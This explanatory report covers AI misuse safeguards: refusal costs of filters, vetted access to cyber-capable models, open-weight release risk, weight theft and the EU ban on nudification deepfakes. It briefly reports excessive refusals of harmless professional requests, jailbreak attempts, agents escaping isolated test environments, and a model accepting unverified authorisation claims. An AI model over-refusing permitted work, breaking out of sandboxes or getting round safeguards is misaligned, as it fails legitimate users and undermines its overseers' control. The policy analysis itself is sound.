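A filter with a low average refusal rate can still refuse many requests from a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If toxicologists sent 0.1% of all requests and received half of the refusals in a system that refuses 0.05% of traffic, the system would refuse a quarter of their requests, while almost nobody else would notice the filter. Doctors treating suspected nerve-agent poisoning could have the same problem, as could artists if an image filter mistook their nude drawings for photographs. The averages that providers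 publish don't show how often this happens in any profession.

OpenAI says that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected the safeguards to interfere more at launch than it eventually intends. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let some vetted security professionals do work that the filters would otherwise block, but this helps only defenders who apply before they need it. thezvi understands from press reports that Hugging Face had no such exemption from Anthropic when it tried to use Claude to respond to an attack.

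Better models can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Filters should improve in both respects as developers collect better examples of difficult cases.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. An input or output classifier can check an exchange without storing anything, but a provider that wants to spot a pattern over several weeks has to store something about each user. Those records may include signs of self-harm or violent intent, which the provider may have inferred wrongly. Staff may also read flagged conversations. A patient who asks about an overdose for medical reasons has good reason to dislike this, even if the system never blocks a request.

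The compute required depends on the type of check. Anthropic's probe needs very little, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools. A smaller company may not be able to afford such monitoring.

### The case for an imperfect filter

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems won't prevent all misuse, but can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to obtain. Under this argument, even a breakable filter is useful if it slows attackers more than it slows everyone else.

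An attacker also leaves a record of failed attempts. In Anthropic's tests of the first system in the table, testers made about 53,000 attempts for every high-risk attack they found. A criminal making that many attempts would risk a ban long before succeeding, if the provider watched for repeated failures and could link attempts made from different accounts. But if a provider refuses 50,000 of 100 million daily requests and only 1,000 of those refusals are correct, banning everyone it refuses would punish mostly innocent people.

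The effort needed to bypass a safeguard matters less once somebody shares a working method, because others can copy it in minutes. The provider of a hosted model can block that method for all users, but only after finding out about it, which is one reason to pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

The protection an imperfect filter gives also depends on how many successful requests the harm requires. Making a weapon takes many correct answers. If a filter misses one request in 20 at random, getting ten different answers will take about 200 attempts on average, and each failure gives the provider another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on such attacks. Someone making an abusive image needs only one success, which takes about 20 attempts on average. The filter would still stop people who give up after a few refusals, and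 if the provider keeps its logs, the failed attempts could help the person pictured show who made the image.

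## When should a developer restrict access or withhold the weights?

Besides trying to filter out harmful requests, a developer can limit who may use a capability or keep the whole model to itself. Stricter limits burden legitimate users more, so the choice depends on how much harm a release would add and what people could do with the extra time if it were delayed.

### From hosting to no release

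Publishing the weights is the least restrictive choice. A stricter one is to keep the weights private but host the model for everyone. The developer can restrict access further by reserving its least filtered version for vetted users, offering the capability only to selected partners, or releasing nothing. Vetting and partner schemes work only if the developer keeps the weights private.

Anthropic applies two of these options to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, released on 9 November, share an underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow Fable to serve all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the same arrangement in September. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help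 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI goes further by training a separate version for restricted access. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra further trained to find software flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and write fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for offensive security testing, get it first. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse.

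Because of this difference, someone who gets past Fable's filters reaches the same weights that Mythos customers use, though the workaround may make the answers worse. Getting past Astra's filters doesn't give a user whatever the extra training added to GPT-6 Cyber.

A developer can also limit the ability itself. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited some research skills that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of its earlier model Opus 5.5. A jailbreak can't expose a skill the model never gained, but vetted users can't use that skill either.

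### What vetted users get

Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme for security work in October. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
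| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking the two higher tiers must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. Members can't yet offer products that let their own customers prompt the model, since that would give unvetted people the same access.

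Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack exercises (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). With ordinary safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model that ordinary users have can therefore complete about two thirds of these attempts, and only the safeguards stop it. The exercises resemble attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to cover, so the 46 blocks are little evidence of how often that tier interrupts defensive work.

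Vetting establishes who somebody is, but an approved employee can still misuse the model, and a thief can use an approved employee's login. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace any access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins. The model is a poor substitute for these checks, because in Anthropic's own tests Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

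A narrow product can reach more people at lower risk. Without joining the verification programme, Claude's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but don't get open-ended use of it. Anthropic has also continued to add vetted groups. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for verified security teams in the US public sector.

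### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with no plan to make it generally available. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft announcement, accidentally made public the month before, warned of coming models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software, and added about 150 more in June.

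Anthropic said in early June that a general release would need safeguards "that we have yet to develop", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). But it released Fable 5 to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were nearly ready or Anthropic settled for less than it first intended.

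The delay did produce results. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. These figures come from Anthropic, partly from a survey of some partners, and they count flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Anthropic says finding flaws is becoming less of a bottleneck, but security teams still have to confirm them, tell the software's makers, and write and install the fixes.

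### GPT-2 and staged release

A staged release makes a model available in steps, so that the developer can observe the effects of each step before taking the next. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

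Two graduate students released their own version of the full-size model in August, using computing worth about $50,000. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. This episode doesn't show which, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

Each of OpenAI's stages was irreversible, but a developer can now host a model first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues point out that partial access lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its plans before taking the irreversible step of publication. But people who plan to misuse the weights have little reason to reveal their plans on a service that keeps logs, and hosting the model doesn't show what they could do by fine-tuning it. A developer would need to test that separately,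 as OpenAI did by training gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The analyst names a specific threat, establishes what people can do with existing tools, examines existing defences, and looks for evidence that the release would add harm. The analyst then assesses how easily society could defend against the added harm and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier misuse studies had covered different steps under different assumptions, which helps explain why they disagreed.

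Suppose Anthropic had considered publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

1. The threat: criminals find unknown flaws in widely used software and break into computers before anyone fixes them.
2. Existing tools: criminals already had human experts and weaker models. AISI judged in April that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take experts days, according to Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*.
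3. Existing defences: software makers issue fixes and organisations install them, often slowly. A downloaded model would have no provider to filter requests or close accounts.
4. Evidence of added harm: Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. This is strong evidence of ability, but some of those flaws would have come to light anyway, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

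A later figure comes closer to measuring what Mythos can find that other models can't. Anthropic says that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 against other leading models, and that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found were missed by all the others.

But criminals can't freely use all those other models, most of which have safeguards of their own. If the best model they could run without restriction found only 200 of the 600 (an invented figure), publishing Mythos would give them 400 more. The same release can therefore look four times as risky depending on the comparison. The right comparison is with what the people who pose the threat could actually use.

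On this evidence, publishing the weights in April would probably have added considerable risk, though nobody could have said how many extra break-ins it would cause. Bug.hr reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities by June. That would have reduced the marginal risk of publishing the weights, but only from attackers who could get GPT-5.5 to help them.

If developers assess only the marginal risk of each release, small increases can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 10%, each may seem tolerable, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A developer can guard against this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date in the past.

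### The US position

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

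President Biden had requested the NTIA's report in an executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the report by encouraging developers to release open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found the same month that no enforceable US framework specifically governed the development or release of such models.

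The government has been more directly involved in releasing the most capable hosted models. On 26 June 2026 it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The government can encourage open weights in general and still control one powerful model, but neither decision shows how it would respond if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

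### Is a few months' delay worth having?

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. Suppose that publishing now instead of in six months would do 5 units of good, but might also do 200 units of harm. If waiting would reveal the danger in time, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and real benefits and harms rarely come in the same units. Waiting also achieves little if nobody tests the model in the meantime.

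One objection to withholding a model is that another developer will soon release an equivalent. Anthropic itself predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Withholding a model therefore delays access to its capabilities only until the most permissive developer able to build an equivalent releases one.

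One argument for restricting access is that the delay gives defenders time to repair software. This supports a temporary restriction in cybersecurity better than an indefinite one. The argument is less persuasive where no comparable repair exists, as with an abusive picture of a colleague.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Quick vetting partly addresses this complaint, but a small charity may not know that the programme exists.

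### Who decides, and who can check

Withholding a model concentrates power in the company that holds it. The first Glasswing partners were mostly American companies. According to Bug.hr, banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access or for the findings, and European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. The June expansion reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw verified access at its sole discretion, so a European power company may depend on a foreign company for its best defensive tools, and at the highest tier on a foreign government as well.

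Publishing the weights would end that dependence, but it would also give attackers the model. Shevlane suggested that an independent body could set the rules for access instead. That body would need enough technical knowledge to judge applications, and governments would have to agree on whom it answers to.

Withholding the weights also hinders outside research, because relearning tests and similar work require retraining the model. Developers do invite some outsiders to test their models. For example, AISI, the evaluation organisation METR and another group tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the developer chooses these testers, whereas anyone who distrusts the published results for an open-weight model can repeat the tests.

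Partial release can recover some of this. A developer could publish a smaller or older version, or let vetted researchers fine-tune the full model on its own computers. Findings from a smaller model may not apply to a larger one. During GPT-2's staged release, for example, OpenAI feared the full model because it wrote better than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning the full model on the developer's computers avoids this problem, but researchers still need the developer's permission and may worry about losing it if they publish embarrassing results.

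### Stolen weights

Keeping the weights private protects the public only as long as nobody steals them. A thief could take the file from the developer's computers, bribe an employee, or break in through a supplier. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. The risk of theft adds up over time. A 2% chance each month would mean about a 17% chance over nine months (1 − 0.98⁹).

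The risk of theft is a weak argument for publishing the weights, though some people argue that they will get out anyway. A spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it secret, and millions of other people still won't have it. The risk is a better reason to strengthen security and not to assume that a hostile state lacks the capability.

Capable models can help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure its training infrastructure. In its controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to escape isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten its network security, but an attacker with a comparable model could look for the flaws that remain.

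Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, through what Anthropic calls "illicit distillation". Securing the weights doesn't protect against this, but access limits and monitoring can slow it down.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Much of the disagreement is about what a developer should do when evidence is scarce. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can reduce its risks effectively. The NTIA instead wanted evidence of harm before it would support restrictions. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

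The burden of proof should depend on how bad and how reversible the worst plausible outcome of releasing a model would be. Requiring proof of safety for every model would keep many useful ones private, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model has no harmful use. But if developers always waited for proof of harm before restricting a model, they would publish one that might help someone cause an epidemic and learn only from the result. A developer can reasonably publish the weights of a model near the level of the best freely available ones unless testing reveals a substantial added risk. If a model is clearly ahead of those in biology or cybersecurity, the developer should withhold the weights until worst-case tests are reassuring, give vetted defenders early access, and announce in advance what evidence would lead it to relax or extend the restriction.

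## What does the law require of a provider whose model could do harm?

In the cases described so far, companies mostly decided for themselves which safeguards to build. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required providers to have adequate safeguards for any image generator they offer in the EU that people could readily use to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers don't have to remove the ability from the model.

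The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Earlier EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped lead the negotiations, said people saw a gap in the law (Euronews, 2026). The European Parliament added the ban to its negotiating position in March, two months after the wave of Grok images, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

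### Which images the ban covers

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Intimate parts include the genitals, bare buttocks and bare female breasts. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as police investigations and testing whether a system complies.

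Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excludes from the ban partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and nothing sexually explicit. The ban therefore does not normally cover the bikini edit of an adult colleague, the example used so far, or many of the pictures that caused the scandal. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini among those that led to the ban, but a generator that could make only such pictures would not violate it. CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images included people in swimwear and underwear, so it does not measure how many images would now be prohibited. X's own rule of 14 January covered bikinis, so it was stricter than EU law on this point.

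The ban also does not cover a tool that only changes the background or brightness of an existing nude photo, even if the person in the photo never agreed to the change.

### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) gives two grounds for prohibiting a system:

prohibited = intended purpose, or (foreseeable and reproducible outcome + no significant technical modification needed + inadequate safeguards)

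The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says about it, including in instructions and advertising. A website that promises to undress anyone in a photo meets the first condition, so it cannot rely on its filters as a defence. A service that makes explicit pictures of consenting adults can be lawful, but recital 12 calls for reliable means of collecting and proving the consent of the person shown. A box for the user to tick is unlikely to be enough, because the user is often not the person shown.

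The second ground matters more for general-purpose models, and all its parts have to apply together.

The ban applies only if the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or the functions it offers users. Since January 2026, no provider of an image editor can plausibly claim that nobody foresaw this use. Because the list includes capabilities, a latent capability can count against a provider even if none of its products advertises it. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, concludes that the ban can apply to everyday image generators.

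The outcome must also be reproducible, so a single chance result should not be enough. Article 5(1a) does not specify how often attempts must succeed for a result to count as reproducible.

The output must be possible to produce without significant technical modification. A nude picture that anyone can get with an ordinary request would count, but one that requires extensive retraining would not. This legal test resembles the definition of a latent capability by its cost, but it depends on how much somebody has to change, while the ratio R compares two costs.

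Finally, a system is unlawful only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the system from generating the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse once the provider has seen or heard of it. A very capable generator with good safeguards is therefore lawful.

The ban also covers use, but only where a "deployer" uses a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. Someone who makes a nude picture of a colleague at home may be committing a crime under other laws, but this ban is aimed at companies and other professional users.

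### What counts as adequate

Recital 12 lists measures that providers could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, limiting use, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. These measures work at different layers, and no provider has to adopt all of them. The measures a provider chooses are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, and hold up against foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

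The standard therefore becomes stricter as safeguards improve. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate in 2028 if competitors have found a cheap way to halve the failure rate.

The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence. The reply from Grok's maker to Virginia and Oregon gave no figures on how well its classifiers work, so it would be a weak defence under the new test. The recital doesn't require perfection, though. X and xAI argued in Amsterdam that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance, and under this ban they wouldn't have to, but they would have to show that failures were rare enough and that they corrected the ones they learned of.

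Whether a correction is reasonable depends on how much control the provider keeps over its system. A provider that runs it through a platform or website could track and report misuse. For open-source releases, recital 12 says only that corrections should be reasonable given how the provider released and distributed the system.

### Three invented cases

In each of these cases, a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a realistic nude, which the ban does cover.

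Suppose a provider removes the "edit image" button from its phone app, but its website still offers the same function with weak filters. The provider is very probably in breach, whether a court treats the app and the website as one system or two, because it still offers something that makes the prohibited material on request. It could keep the function on both if it put adequate filters on both. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, similarly reads the ban as applying only to the part of a general-purpose system that generates the prohibited content.

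**An API with no output filter** relies on the model's refusals, which in this example stop 90% of requests for a nude edit. The missing filter isn't a breach in itself, since recital 12 only gives examples. But if each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once, so the result looks reproducible. An output filter that caught 95% of the remaining pictures would lower that chance to about 2.5%, if its failures were independent too. Leading providers already check finished images, so a provider that doesn't would struggle to show that its safeguards match the state of the art.

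The law is less clear about who is responsible. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. A company that builds a photo app on the API clearly offers its own system. The API's provider could argue that it supplies only a model, but that argument is weak if the API includes its own editing function and filters, because the API then looks much like a finished product.

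**An open-weight model that needs fine-tuning first.** A developer leaves nude pictures out of the training data and publishes the weights. The model draws unconvincing bodies until somebody fine-tunes it. If that takes 20,000 pictures and a week on rented chips, the modification is surely significant and the developer is not in breach. The answer is much less certain if it takes 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer, which the Oxford Internet Institute found can be enough to add a particular face to a generator. The developer could argue that any retraining is a technical modification, and a regulator could reply that such an easy one is not significant.

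Many people would instead download a variant that somebody else had made. Köver writes that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result, which counts as a new development. Article 5(1a) does not state this, but it is a plausible reading because a variant published for making nudes has its own prohibited purpose. The rule would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

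### Guidelines and the charge of vagueness

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines to explain how it applies. The Commission is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The guidelines will probably not settle how the ban applies. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding and says authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice, which may not rule on this ban for years.

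Until then, critics can fairly call the standard vague. "Significant", "adequate" and "reliably" are matters of degree, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The vagueness may lead some providers to block medical images and artistic nudes, and may let others claim that a poor filter was reasonable. A fixed list of required safeguards would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and a small app and a leading image model don't need the same measures. The limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures is also part of Recital 14's case that the ban is a proportionate restriction of free expression and business. The flexible wording seems the better choice if regulators soon publish failure rates they accept or reject.

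Another criticism is that victims have to be identifiable, which the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz says sets a higher threshold for protection, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. A picture with the face cropped out could humiliate a woman whose friends recognise her tattoo, and she might have to show that it depicts her. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted in the same article, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. Recital 12 partly adopts this approach for services intended to make explicit images, but not for general-purpose generators.

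### Enforcement on the first day

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is also responsible for systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X meets both conditions. A national authority supervises a small "nudify" site that runs on somebody else's open-weight model.

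Many of those authorities are not ready. More than a year after the deadline for appointing them, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not done so, and eleven more of the 27 member states had made only temporary appointments, UA.News reports. Attack of the Fanboy also cites a warning from Tech Policy Press that many national authorities may lack the legal powers they need. Germany is further along and has given the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which Köver says has received more than 40 new posts for it. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the ban took effect.

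Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The research came from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, reports that the researchers tested the sites with a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a person. No site refused it. Eight started undressing the figure without payment, and five delivered a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly as a box to tick. The picture didn't show a real person, so the tests didn't produce prohibited material, but the sites evidently had no effective check that would have stopped them from producing it.

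Visits over later months will be better evidence of the ban's effect than its first afternoon. Regulators can compare them with October, when the ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Even a large fall could partly reflect users who disguise their location or switch to less popular sites. 444 cites a separate count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found 181 nudify sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026.

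A site whose anonymous owner is outside the EU may ignore a fine, but it still depends on other companies. Eight of the ten sites let users log in with a Google account, all ten used Cloudflare's network services, and at least five accepted payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify apps, but its announcement names no payment companies. Bereziuk reports in *One in six female MEPs has fallen victim to pornographic deepfakes* that Agora would extend responsibility to payment systems and domain registrars. Doing so could work better than pursuing each site, because a new site is easy to set up but still needs a way to take money.

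The ban may have more effect on large providers because they have assets in the EU to lose. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects it at least to make large companies think more about protective measures.

### Other laws applied to Grok

The ban took effect almost eleven months after X restricted Grok, so regulators and courts have had to deal with the January images under other laws.

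The Commission opened a case against X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. A Commission spokesperson said platforms had to "get their own house in order", according to stiripesurse.ro's *Nudification blocks*. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega writes in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that regulators can order a platform such as X to change a feature or switch it off, and that large fines are likely if it doesn't. But the DSA case concerns X as a platform, so it is less suited to Grok's own website or API. The case has also been slow, and on 30 September 119 MEPs were still calling for the investigation to be finished quickly, according to Bereziuk. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA at the end of 2025, but for other offences, including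 its failure to give researchers access to public data. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* calls that fine a positive but hesitant step after such long-running violations.

In the UK, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which sets platforms' duties on illegal content. By May, according to Digital Watch, the British government was also legislating against nudification tools themselves and planning to regulate AI chatbots. It intended to issue guidance under which internet providers would block sites that refuse to comply.

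The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps a woman whose picture is circulating on X, but it does little about a picture that somebody makes in the Grok app and keeps, or about the app itself. Virginia and Oregon have tried to fill this gap with consumer law, which applies if the company misled people about its safeguards. A provider that made no promises would be harder to sue this way.

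Canada's privacy commissioner took another approach in January, when he extended an existing investigation of X to xAI. Under privacy law, the central issue is whether the company had valid consent to use people's personal information to create deepfakes. That law could cover a bikini edit that the EU ban excludes, because a recognisable photo of a clothed person is personal information.

### Capabilities or content?

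Just Security's article on Grok argued that regulators should govern a model's capabilities as well as the content people make with it. Rules on content usually apply only after someone has posted an image, and the person pictured has to find every copy. A rule that makes a provider install a good filter can prevent thousands of images, including private ones that no one would have reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on 2 December that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP and one of the architects of the ban, told an interviewer that he wanted to ban the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms.

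The objection to prohibiting a capability itself is that most capabilities have lawful uses. The skills needed for a nude edit also serve medical illustration, art and apps that let shoppers try on clothes. Recital 12 accordingly states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or edit images. A rule about what a model is able to draw also cannot take account of consent. If the law required that a model be incapable of nude edits, as the US attorneys general asked of Grok, developers could not rely on unlearning or data filtering to comply. The only sure way might be to withdraw an editor that most people use harmlessly.

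For open-weight models, the objection is also that some developers could not afford to comply. Köver cites a warning from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies.

Article 5(1a) is a compromise between these positions. A foreseeable harmful capability creates a duty, which the provider can meet with safeguards. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority has said the rules are about purpose and use, not technology. That is true of the first ground but not entirely of the second, which expressly includes a system's capabilities.

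The compromise works better for hosted models, whose providers can add filters without changing the weights, than for models that people can download. The Next Web argues that bans target apps while the capability stays available on sites such as Hugging Face. The non-profit AI Forensics audited "Spaces" on that site and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Because a Space is a small hosted app that runs a model, the EU ban could apply to whoever publishes one. The Next Web's argument is stronger for the weights, since a file of weights alone may not count as a system.

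The objection from lawful uses is weaker where such uses are few, as with detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The AI Act already regulates the most powerful general-purpose models more directly, by requiring their developers to test them and reduce "systemic risks", whichever products the models end up in.
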